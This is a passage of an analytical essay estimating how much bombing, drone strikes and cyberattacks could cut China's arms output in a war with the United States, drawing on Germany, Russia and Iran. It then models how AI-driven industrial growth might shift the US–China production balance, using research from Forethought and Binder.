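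The campaign also demanded a great deal from the Allies. They lost about 40,000 aircraft and nearly 160,000 airmen in the European air war as a whole, and Britain devoted 40 to 50 percent of its war production to its air forces. But Germany had to divert production too. Speer estimated that air defence took between a fifth and a half of its output of various weapons, ammunition and electronics in 1944.

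O'Brien is right to measure the loss from attacks as the gap between what a country makes and what it would have made without them. But if China was on course to triple its output and lost 25 percent of that higher output, it would still be making more than twice as much as before the war.

### Russian refineries and arms plants

Ukraine has attacked Russian oil refineries with long-range drones for more than two years. Estimates of the damage vary widely:

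| Date | Estimate |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | At least 17% of capacity disrupted |
| 4 October 2026 | 51% of capacity disabled |
| 10 November 2026 | About 30% lost since late October |
| Mid-November 2026 | 45% lost since late October |

The first is a Reuters calculation relayed by Denisova (2025) in *Ukrainian strikes disrupt around 17% of Russia’s oil refining capacity, Reuters reports*. The second is a claim by Ukraine's defence ministry in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's deep strikes have wrecked over half of Russia's oil refining capacity* (2026). The last two appear in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian strikes cut Russia's oil refining capacity by 30%, Reuters reports* and in *Ukrainian Drone Strikes Cut Russian Refining Capacity by 45 Percent*, a summary by the news aggregator Head Topics.

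The 45 percent fall looks larger because it is measured from a brief peak. Ukrainian strikes eased for about two weeks after President Trump announced an energy ceasefire on 11 October. Russian refining grew by 25 percent between the start and the second half of that month, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian forces attacked about 30 oil refineries in aggressor state Russia*. In November, refineries processed an average of slightly more than 500,000 tons a day, only 5 to 10 percent less than in September and October.

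Russia processed about 730,000 tons a day in 2024, so the loss over those three months was roughly a quarter. Ukraine had carried out more than 100 strikes on refineries that accounted for about 80 percent of the country's refining capacity. The loss was modest for so many damaged plants, which suggests that Russia repaired them quickly or had spare capacity.

Measuring the harm in tons of crude oil may understate it, because a refinery can start processing crude again while the complex units that turn oil into petrol and diesel are still broken. Ukraine's defence ministry says those units take six to eight months to restore, according to UA.News' *Ukraine has reduced its oil refining in Russia by 30%* (2026). Russia has restricted fuel exports, rationed petrol at filling stations and bought fuel abroad. These measures put the burden on drivers and the treasury first, much as Germany put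 it on civilians.

Less is known about the strikes on Russian arms plants, because neither side publishes reliable output figures. Ukraine first attacked the site of Russia's main Shahed drone factory in April 2024, but Russia has launched far more Shaheds since then than it had before. Ukraine stopped production at Russia's only optical fibre factory, but Russia's purchases from China suggest that losing the only factory for a product may not matter much if a friendly country sells it.

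### Ukrainian power and drone workshops

Russia has done more damage to Ukraine's electricity supply than Ukraine has done to Russian refining. Zelensky said in June 2024 that Russian strikes had destroyed 9 gigawatts of generating capacity, equal to half of the previous winter's peak demand. Yet Ukraine's drone production kept growing rapidly.

Drone assembly needs little power, so a workshop can run on a diesel generator. Ukrainian companies have spread the work among many small sites, some in ordinary buildings, so a missile that destroys one workshop reduces the country's output very little. Large factories are more exposed. In August 2025 Russian missiles hit a plant that the Turkish company Baykar was building near Kyiv. The plant had already been attacked several times.

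This record casts some doubt on the Bombing Survey's judgement that the Allies should have attacked German power stations. But Ukraine imports electricity, components and complete weapons from countries that Russia doesn't bomb. Germany had no such help, and China might get little in a war with the United States except what came overland from Russia.

### Iranian missile factories

Israel's strikes on Iran's missile industry are the most favourable recent case for the attacker. In October 2024 Israel destroyed about a dozen of the large mixers that Iran used to make solid rocket fuel. Iran had few mixers, and Western export controls made them hard to replace, so Israeli officials expected production to suffer for a year or more. But Israel attacked missile plants again in June 2025, partly because it believed Iran was rapidly increasing missile production.

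Satellite images from later in 2025 showed Iran rebuilding. In the first four days of the 2026 war, Iran fired nearly as many ballistic missiles as in the whole twelve-day war of June 2025. Most may have come from old stocks, so the total is weak evidence of how much Iran was producing. American and Israeli forces then attacked the factories again.

No independent source has measured how much output Iran lost. Iran probably made few solid-fuel missiles for some months after each attack, but Israel attacked three times in 17 months because the earlier damage hadn't lasted. Israel gained control of the air over much of Iran within days, which the United States could not expect over China.

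### Missiles for a campaign against China

China has far more industrial sites than Germany or Iran had, and many are deep inland. Some are there because Mao Zedong's government began moving arms factories into remote mountain areas in the 1960s to protect them from American and Soviet attack. China still builds aircraft and missiles in several inland provinces. Its transport would also be harder to paralyse than Germany's, because trucks can drive around a broken bridge and they carry about three-quarters of China's freight by weight, compared with less than 3 percent of freight in Germany's case.

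Stopping production at 200 plants would take roughly 4,000 missiles per round of attacks, assuming each plant requires ten hits and Chinese air defences stop half the missiles. The United States had about 3,600 Tomahawks and JASSM-ERs after the fighting with Iran, and it would need most of them against the invasion fleet and its bases. If American missile factories reached their planned output of about 1,860 a year and every new missile went to this campaign, each new round would take about 26 months to prepare. With repairs lasting 28 weeks, the 200 plants would lose about 12 percent of their output on average.

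These numbers are illustrative, and modern accuracy might allow fewer than ten hits. In the Second World War, only about 20 percent of American bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, while a modern missile usually lands within a few metres. But hitting a factory does not necessarily destroy its ability to produce, because machine tools can survive under a collapsed roof, as some did in Germany.

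Stealth bombers would ease the missile shortage because they could drop cheap guided bombs instead. The United States has only about 19 B-2s and is just starting to receive their successor, the B-21. If a force lost 5 percent of its aircraft on each mission, 40 percent would be gone after ten missions. A design lead that made bombers almost impossible to detect would help more here than better guidance, because the bombers could strike repeatedly.

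Cheap drones are another way to strike factories repeatedly. Ukraine's drones regularly reach targets 1,500 kilometres away, and it reported a strike at 3,200 kilometres in September 2026. American drones could reach much of coastal China from allied territory if the allies agreed. But these drones carry small warheads, and China could build more drones and use them to attack the American drones' bases.

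### Nuclear limits on attacking a homeland

Unlike Germany and Iran, China has nuclear weapons. The Pentagon estimates that it has at least 600 warheads, and its missiles can reach American cities. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, but some of its military writing gives reason to doubt that promise. *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns*, a Chinese text from 2004, discusses lowering the nuclear threshold if an enemy threatens conventional attacks on targets such as nuclear plants, large dams or major cities.

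An attack could also frighten China's leaders more than the attacker intended. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that American strikes on conventional missiles, radars and command posts could look like the start of an attempt to disarm China's nuclear force. Strikes on factories are less likely to cause that misunderstanding than strikes on missile bases. But American aircraft would probably have to attack the air defences before they could reach plants far inland.

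Russia provides the best evidence that a nuclear power can tolerate such attacks. Ukraine has struck Russian refineries, arms plants and even bomber bases without provoking nuclear retaliation. This is weaker evidence about China, because Ukraine's small drones do limited damage and can't threaten the survival of Russia's nuclear force. An American campaign large enough to cripple Chinese industry would alarm China much more.

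The nuclear danger therefore grows as the attack succeeds. A president might accept the risk of a few strikes on missile factories but refuse a campaign like the one that collapsed Germany's economy. Cancian and colleagues advise the United States not to plan on striking the mainland. If it followed that advice, missiles and bombs would destroy none of China's industrial base.

### Attacks on American plants

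China could answer an attack on its factories with attacks on American ones. Few Chinese conventional missiles can reach the US mainland, but the shipyards of US allies Japan and South Korea are well within range, and American factories are exposed to sabotage, cyberattack and drones launched from nearby. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used them to damage bombers thousands of kilometres from the front.

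The United States also has fewer plants to lose, and a single production line makes both JASSMs and LRASMs. CSIS's *Energy Infrastructure and the Defense Industrial Base* counts only four primary aluminium smelters in the country and puts about a third of its chipmaking capacity in Texas. A five-day winter storm there in February 2021 shut down several chip plants, and the companies lost weeks of production and hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of unfinished chips.

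American agencies warned in 2024 that Chinese hackers had already gained access to networks that run energy, water and transport systems. If each country's attacks cut the other's output by the same share, the ratio of Chinese to American output wouldn't change. If China made three missiles for each American one, losing 20 percent of its output would lower the ratio to 2.4 if America lost nothing, but only to 2.7 if America lost 10 percent.

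### Finding targets and attacking software with AI

Better AI might help most with choosing targets. The Bombing Survey described American intelligence on the German economy as inadequate and found that planners had overestimated how easily Germany could reroute electricity. An AI system that combined satellite images, trade records and intercepted messages could find scarce machines or parts that human analysts had missed. It could also detect when a plant had restarted and recommend another strike before repairs had gone far.

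The defender can use AI for the same problem. Its planners could look for scarce parts before a war, stockpile them and find substitutes soon after an attack. Dispersed workshops and decoys would also deprive the attacker's AI of information. Even with perfect target selection, the attacker would have the same number of missiles, which was already the limiting factor in the example of 200 plants.

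Cyberattacks avoid that limit. In September 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover, a large British carmaker, for about five weeks. A plant that stops for that long loses about 10 percent of its annual output. If the leader could do the same to a third of China's arms plants, China would lose about 3 percent of its annual arms output. An attack that damaged machines could have a larger effect, but the best-known example suggests the effect would be temporary. The Stuxnet software destroyed about 1,000 Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months.

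An AI model that finds software flaws, such as Mythos, could let the leader attack many more factories at once. A lead of six to twelve months would probably be most valuable for such attacks, but only until China disconnected machines, restored software from backups and fixed the flaws.

### A range for lost output

The loss depends mainly on what kind of attack the United States is able and willing to make:

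| Kind of attack | Share of China's arms output lost | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack and sabotage only | 0 to 10% | 1 to 3 months |
| Limited missile and drone strikes as well | 5 to 20% | 3 to 12 months |
| Repeated strikes with control of the air | 25 to 75% | As long as the strikes continue |

The middle row assumes somewhat less damage than Russia's loss of about a quarter of its refining, because there are more arms plants than refineries and they are easier to disperse. The last row is based on Germany, and damage on that scale is very unlikely against a nuclear-armed China with strong air defences. Large warships are an exception in each row, because China can't hide or disperse a major shipyard and replacing a damaged dock could take more than a year.

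China's total arms output would plausibly fall by 0 to 20 percent for 1 to 12 months, most likely by 5 to 10 percent for 3 to 6 months.

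## Allowing for AI that speeds up production itself

Since attacks on China's factories would probably achieve little, the United States might do better to raise its own output. The estimates so far assume that industry in both countries grows at ordinary rates. AI that could run factories, and eventually build them, might change the balance more than any bombing campaign. But both countries would use it, so the balance would depend on whose industry it sped up more.

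### From coached workers to robot factories

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note, and they expect three stages:

| Stage | How it works | Estimated rate |
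|---|---|---|
| AI-directed human labour | AI watches workers through cameras and microphones and tells each one what to do | One-time rise in output of about ten times |
| Autonomous robot factories | Robots replace human workers and make more robots | Doubling in about a year at first, then faster |
| Nanotechnology | Extremely small machines build almost any structure | Doubling in days or weeks at the fastest |

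AI-directed labour matters most for a war in the next few years, because it needs no new robots. The tenfold estimate comes from multiplying a doubling from more productive workers, a tripling from better-run firms and another doubling from office workers who move to manual jobs. The product is twelve, which is rounded down to ten.

Even a tenfold increase in weapons production is hard to believe. The tripling comes from the gap between the best firms and the average one, but part of that gap is often due to better machines, which advice can't provide. A plant that already runs 80 hours a week can only about double its hours, so to produce ten times as much, its machines would also have to work nearly five times as fast. It would also need about ten times as much steel, electricity and parts. A missile factory that is short of samarium magnets might gain almost nothing from directing its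 workers better.

For robot factories, the two Forethought researchers estimate the time to the first doubling in two ways. American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so it could in principle reproduce that capital in about two years. (The note has "billion" instead of "trillion", which must be a slip.) They think AI control could make this two to four times as fast. The other estimate starts with a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 worth of work a year and so pays for itself in five months. They lengthen that to one or two years to allow for the cost of rapid factory construction, then shorten it to about one year to account for cheap AI replacing human managers and engineers.

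Neither estimate is precise. The first assumes that all manufactured goods, including food and furniture, could become part of a new factory. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate as robots get cheaper. They expect the cost of a robot to halve, and the growth rate to double, with every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first lasts a year. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take eighteen months, and the next three take nine months. If this pattern continued, any number of doublings would fit into six years, which is impossible, so some physical limit must eventually stop the acceleration. They put the shortest doubling time at days or weeks because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, though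 robots, unlike these animals, need chip plants to reproduce.

The wartime cost data suggest a slower acceleration. If cost halves after three doublings, the learning rate is 21 percent, close to Wright's original figure. After allowing for time, Lafond and colleagues found rates of 4 to 14 percent, which imply that halving the cost takes 5 to 17 doublings. At 4 percent, the number of robots would have to grow more than 100,000-fold before growth became twice as fast.

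### Doubling every year without new technology

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) reaches a similar rate with a more careful argument. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and argues that such AI could also control robots. He assumes no new science.

A simplified example shows why growth could be so fast. Suppose an automated economy has $100 of machines, robots and buildings, and each year makes $90 of goods after paying for materials. Replacing worn-out equipment takes $20, which leaves $70 for expansion. If that $70 is reinvested continuously, the capital grows at 70 percent a year and doubles in ln 2 ÷ 0.70, or about one year. Today's economy can't do this because extra machines would have no workers to run them, and because it consumes about four-fifths of what it produces.

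In a real economy, steel can't take the place of electricity, so Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. The American tables for 2017 cover 402 industries. He looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest together, a method that comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. His results depend on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Doubling time |
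|---|---|
| Nearly everything reinvested | About 1 year |
| The same, with construction delays | Well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | Closer to 2 years than 1 |

The cost of robots hardly affects these figures. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in six weeks. Even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely slow growth.

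Yearly doubling applies to an automated economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has few autonomous robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double, which is longer than most of the wars considered here, and another two to double again.

His best evidence for the method is that Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed it, used his tables in 1945 to project America's steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. That shows the tables can handle five years of fairly ordinary growth, but an economy that suddenly stopped needing workers would be a much harder test.

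Input-output tables can also understate the harm from a shortage of a cheap material. Binder points out that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would do little to slow growth. That is a good argument about the long run, when companies have time to open mines and refineries. But in the first year of a war, manufacturers could not buy samarium at any price if the only working refineries were in China.

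Binder also argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could do it, and production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. Slow adoption, he argues, would only delay the explosion, and a delay of a few years is small compared with the uncertainty about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

That reply works for when rapid growth begins, but not for who gets ahead. The leader's AI is only six to twelve months ahead, so if the leader's companies took a year longer than China's to adopt AI, they would lose the whole lead. Adoption of new technology has sometimes been very slow. The first automatic telephone exchange opened in 1892, and the Bell System, America's dominant telephone company, didn't replace its last manual one until 1978.

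### What sceptical economists expect

Davidson concedes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that most economists don't expect even human-level AI to speed up growth much. The best-known low estimate is by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated that AI would add about 1 percent to American GDP over ten years. He multiplied the share of work that AI could profitably take over in that time, about 5 percent, by an average cost saving of about 14 percent. That gives a productivity gain of 0.7 percent, and extra investment adds a little more to GDP.

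Binder objects that this essentially freezes AI at its 2023 level for a decade. He is right that the estimate looks dated, because AI has improved enormously since 2023. But tripling both of Acemoglu's figures would still give a productivity gain of only about 6 percent over ten years. Yearly doubling requires AI to replace nearly all industrial labour, including physical work.

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, told Info-Tech that he expects AI to raise productivity, though perhaps by less than many people hope and only for a short time. He noted that computers never delivered growth like that of 1920 to 1970, partly because they created fewer new products and industries than the car and other inventions of that period did.

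These economists and Binder disagree mainly about whether full automation will happen, rather than about its effects. Binder says that current systems are not close to human-level AI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed. The sceptics' figures are therefore the better guide to factory output for a war in the next year or two. On those figures, AI hardly changes the balance. American factories produce about as much as they did in 2007. If AI raised their growth to 3 percent a year while China's factories grew by 5 percent, the gap would keep widening.

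### How long the leader would take to catch up

Suppose the rival's industry makes *R* times as much as the leader's. The leader's output doubles every *d* years and the rival's every *e* years. After *t* years, the leader's output has grown by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) and the rival's by 2^(*t*/*e*). The leader catches up after

*t* = log₂(*R*) ÷ (1/*d* − 1/*e*) years.

The numerator is the number of doublings by which the leader trails, and the denominator is the number it gains each year.

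| Doubling times in years | *R* = 2 | *R* = 3 | *R* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader 1, rival 12 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Leader 1, rival 3 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| Leader 2, rival 3 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 20 |
| Both 3 | never | never | never |

A rival that doubles every twelve years is growing at about 6 percent a year, roughly the recent growth of Chinese industry.

The leader can catch up only if it keeps its faster growth for the whole period. If the rival gets equally good AI after *h* years, the leader's relative gain stops at a factor of

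2^(*h* × (1/*d* − 1/*e*)).

If the leader's industry doubles every year and its rival's doubles every three years, a half-year head start increases the leader's capacity relative to the rival's by 26 percent, and a full year increases it by 59 percent. A lead of six to twelve months would therefore reduce a Chinese advantage of two to three times to between 1.3 and 2.4 times. After that, both industries would grow at the same rate and the ratio would stay constant.

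Binder writes that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. That is true only if the rival's industry doesn't grow at all in those two years. If the rival's industry doubles every three years, the leader's production grows 2.5 times relative to the rival's. That would bring a country that started with a third to a half of the rival's production roughly level.

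The slow first doubling weakens the case further. If American industrial output followed Binder's schedule for electricity while China's grew at 6 percent a year, America would need about five years to close a twofold gap and six to close a threefold one. Arms production could rise sooner than electricity generation because it is a much smaller part of the economy. But a one-year head start at the beginning of the transition would increase output by only about 12 percent.

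### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Davidson's Forethought essay makes the strongest claim for the AI leader. He asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone, by growing until its economy was far larger than everyone else's.

His argument depends on growth that speeds up as an economy gets bigger. Once AI and robots can do all the work, more output buys more workers, who produce more output. If the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, then

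d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*², which gives *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*).

The equation predicts infinite output at time 1/(*kY*₀), so it can describe only part of the path. The bigger economy reaches that point first. Here is what happens to two economies with equal AI when one starts twice as large:

| Share of the time to the larger economy's limit | Larger | Smaller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
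| 50% | 4 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 75% | 8 | 1.6 | 5 |
| 90% | 20 | 1.8 | 11 |

Davidson applies the equation to GDP, and the United States has the largest GDP, about a quarter of the world total. But in this scenario growth comes from robots and factories building more robots and factories, and China has more factories. If industrial output is the right measure, the equation predicts that China would pull away from the United States when both have equally good AI.

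One objection Davidson considers to his own argument is that if countries trade, the bigger trading bloc grows faster, so the three-quarters of the world economy outside the United States could combine and outgrow it. A leader would need more than half of world output to prevent this. He thinks AI might raise America's share that far, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, though that took generations. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25 percent to about 73 percent. A bloc of the United States and its allies already has more than half.

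No country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might briefly cut every country's output to a third, and thinks a leading country might accept that in return for lasting dominance. It might in peacetime, but during a war the same cut could leave it without the weapons it needed that year.

Davidson finds the objection from technological diffusion fairly convincing. A follower can copy what the leader had to discover, for example by training its own models on the outputs of the leader's AI or by taking apart a robot it has bought. To prevent this, the American government would have to block sales that its own companies badly wanted to make. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. Economist Phil Trammell discussed on Forethought's *ForeCast*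 podcast why automation could end catch-up growth between rich and poor countries. If it did, diffusion would help followers less than it has in the past.

The essay sets military intervention aside, which is a serious omission for this comparison because a rival that saw itself falling behind permanently would have a reason to fight before the difference became too large.

The military value of outgrowing a rival is also uncertain. In a 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discuss why having double a rival's GDP could mean thirty years of technological advantage. A country's output has usually taken roughly thirty years to double. But doubling output brings that advantage only if the growth comes from better technology, and in Binder's model it comes entirely from building more of the same machines. China's weapons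 are not thirty years ahead of America's, even though its factories already make two to three times as much.

### When factories are the scarce input

The opposite answer is that abundant AI makes factories and manual workers more valuable, because they become the inputs in short supply. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-founded a company that aims to automate all work, told Patel that calling the effect of AI an "intelligence explosion" is like calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines made far more power available, but they also needed mines, railways and many other things.

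Daniel Kokotajlo expects much faster AI progress than most people do. But according to Rodriguez's summary of an interview with him, he too thinks that once human-level AI exists in data centres, the main bottleneck will be giving it a physical presence and infrastructure.

Davidson's Forethought essay describes how this could spread industry beyond the leader. German workers might follow an American AI system's instructions to build advanced robots with German machines, and those robots would then build the next generation in Germany too. Since most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, he expects most manufacturing after human-level AI to happen abroad unless the US government stops it. The United States wouldn't sell such help to China during a war, so China would have to rely on its own weaker AI. But the United States could use the same method with factories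 in Japan, South Korea and Europe.

A standard economists' formula shows how much weaker China's AI could be. Suppose output is proportional to *K*ᵃ × *A*¹⁻ᵃ, where *K* is the industrial base and *A* is the amount of useful AI work. A country with 2.5 times the industrial base stays ahead until the leader has this many times as much useful AI work:

| *a* | AI advantage the leader needs |
|---|---|
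| 0.5 | 2.5 times |
| 0.67 | about 6 times |
| 0.8 | 39 times |

Nobody knows the right value of *a* for an economy with advanced AI. Binder's model suggests a high value, because AI labour in the model is so cheap that the stock of machines limits the pace of production. China is the world's largest maker of machine tools, which Binder expects to be among the first things to run short.

But a country can add more output than its rival and still lose ground in relative terms. Suppose America starts with 1 unit of factory output and China with 2.5, and American AI raises output by 50 percent while weaker Chinese AI raises it by 30 percent. America adds 0.5 units and China adds 0.75, but the ratio of Chinese to American output falls from 2.5 to about 2.2. That helps America in any battle where relative numbers matter. To widen its relative lead, China would have to put AI to work faster or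 reinvest more of what its factories make.

On the Forethought podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could "lose the race to AGI, but win the race to industrial dominance", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI. One possible reason is that such states can hold down consumption and override local opposition to new plants. China already invests about 40 percent of its GDP, compared with about 20 percent in the United States.

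Suppose, using Binder's figures, that America automates a year before China but reinvests only half its output, so its industry doubles every 20 months. If Chinese industry didn't grow during that year, America would gain 52 percent on it. If China then reinvested everything and doubled its industry every year, it would restore the original ratio in 18 months and pull further ahead after that. China couldn't reinvest everything, because it has to feed its people, but a smaller difference in investment would have the same effect more slowly.

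The leader would also bring some manufacturing home. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* notes that if intelligence became abundant, the United States would have an incentive to rebuild its own industry and exclude other countries. Allies that expected this might be slower to let America use their factories.

### What the catch-up formula leaves out

The formula treats each doubling time as fixed, but several things could change it during a war.

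A shortage of advanced chips could slow the leader more than Binder's averages suggest. These chips are a small share of total output, but a war over Taiwan could cut off most of the supply just when the leader needed them for its new robots. China would also be short of computing power to run its factories.

Electricity is one of the slowest parts of the economy to expand in Binder's model. China has been adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, so it would find it easier to power a large number of new factories.

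Regulation could slow either country. Binder accepts that regulation would delay automation but thinks competition would defeat any attempt to stop it, because a country that refused to automate would see its rivals grow richer and stronger. Forethought's notes on a podcast with him give a doubling time of roughly a year, even under heavy regulation. That seems optimistic for the United States, where getting permission to build a single long power line can take years.

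Theft reduces the head start directly. If China stole the leader's best model on the day it was finished, *h* would be close to zero and the 26 percent gain would disappear. China would still need enough chips to run many copies.

War also slows growth, because a factory that makes missiles isn't making machine tools. If both countries devoted half their output to weapons, Binder's figures imply that doubling times would lengthen by about two-thirds. In the example with doubling times of one and three years, the leader would then need 2.5 years instead of 1.5 to close a twofold gap. An automated industry would also give the enemy new targets, because one attack on a data centre or its power supply could stop many factories at once.

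### A range for the effect of AI on production

AI's effect on production is easiest to express as a factor by which to multiply China's production advantage. Below 1, the factor helps the United States:

| Case | Factor |
|---|---|
| AI improves existing factories but people still do most of the physical work | 0.85 to 1.15 |
| Full automation, with America 6 to 12 months ahead | 0.6 to 1.6 |
| Full automation, with America 2 to 3 years ahead and diffusion blocked | 0.1 to 0.4 |

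The range in the first row is a judgement, since no one has measured how much AI speeds up arms production in either country. In the second row, the low figure assumes a one-year American head start at the faster doubling times. The high figure is the result after three years if America starts six months ahead but reinvests half as much of its output as China does. The last row requires a much longer lead than America has now, and a value of 0.4 would only bring the two countries roughly level.

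For a war in the next few years, AI would plausibly multiply China's production advantage by 0.6 to 1.6, most likely by 0.9 to 1.1.
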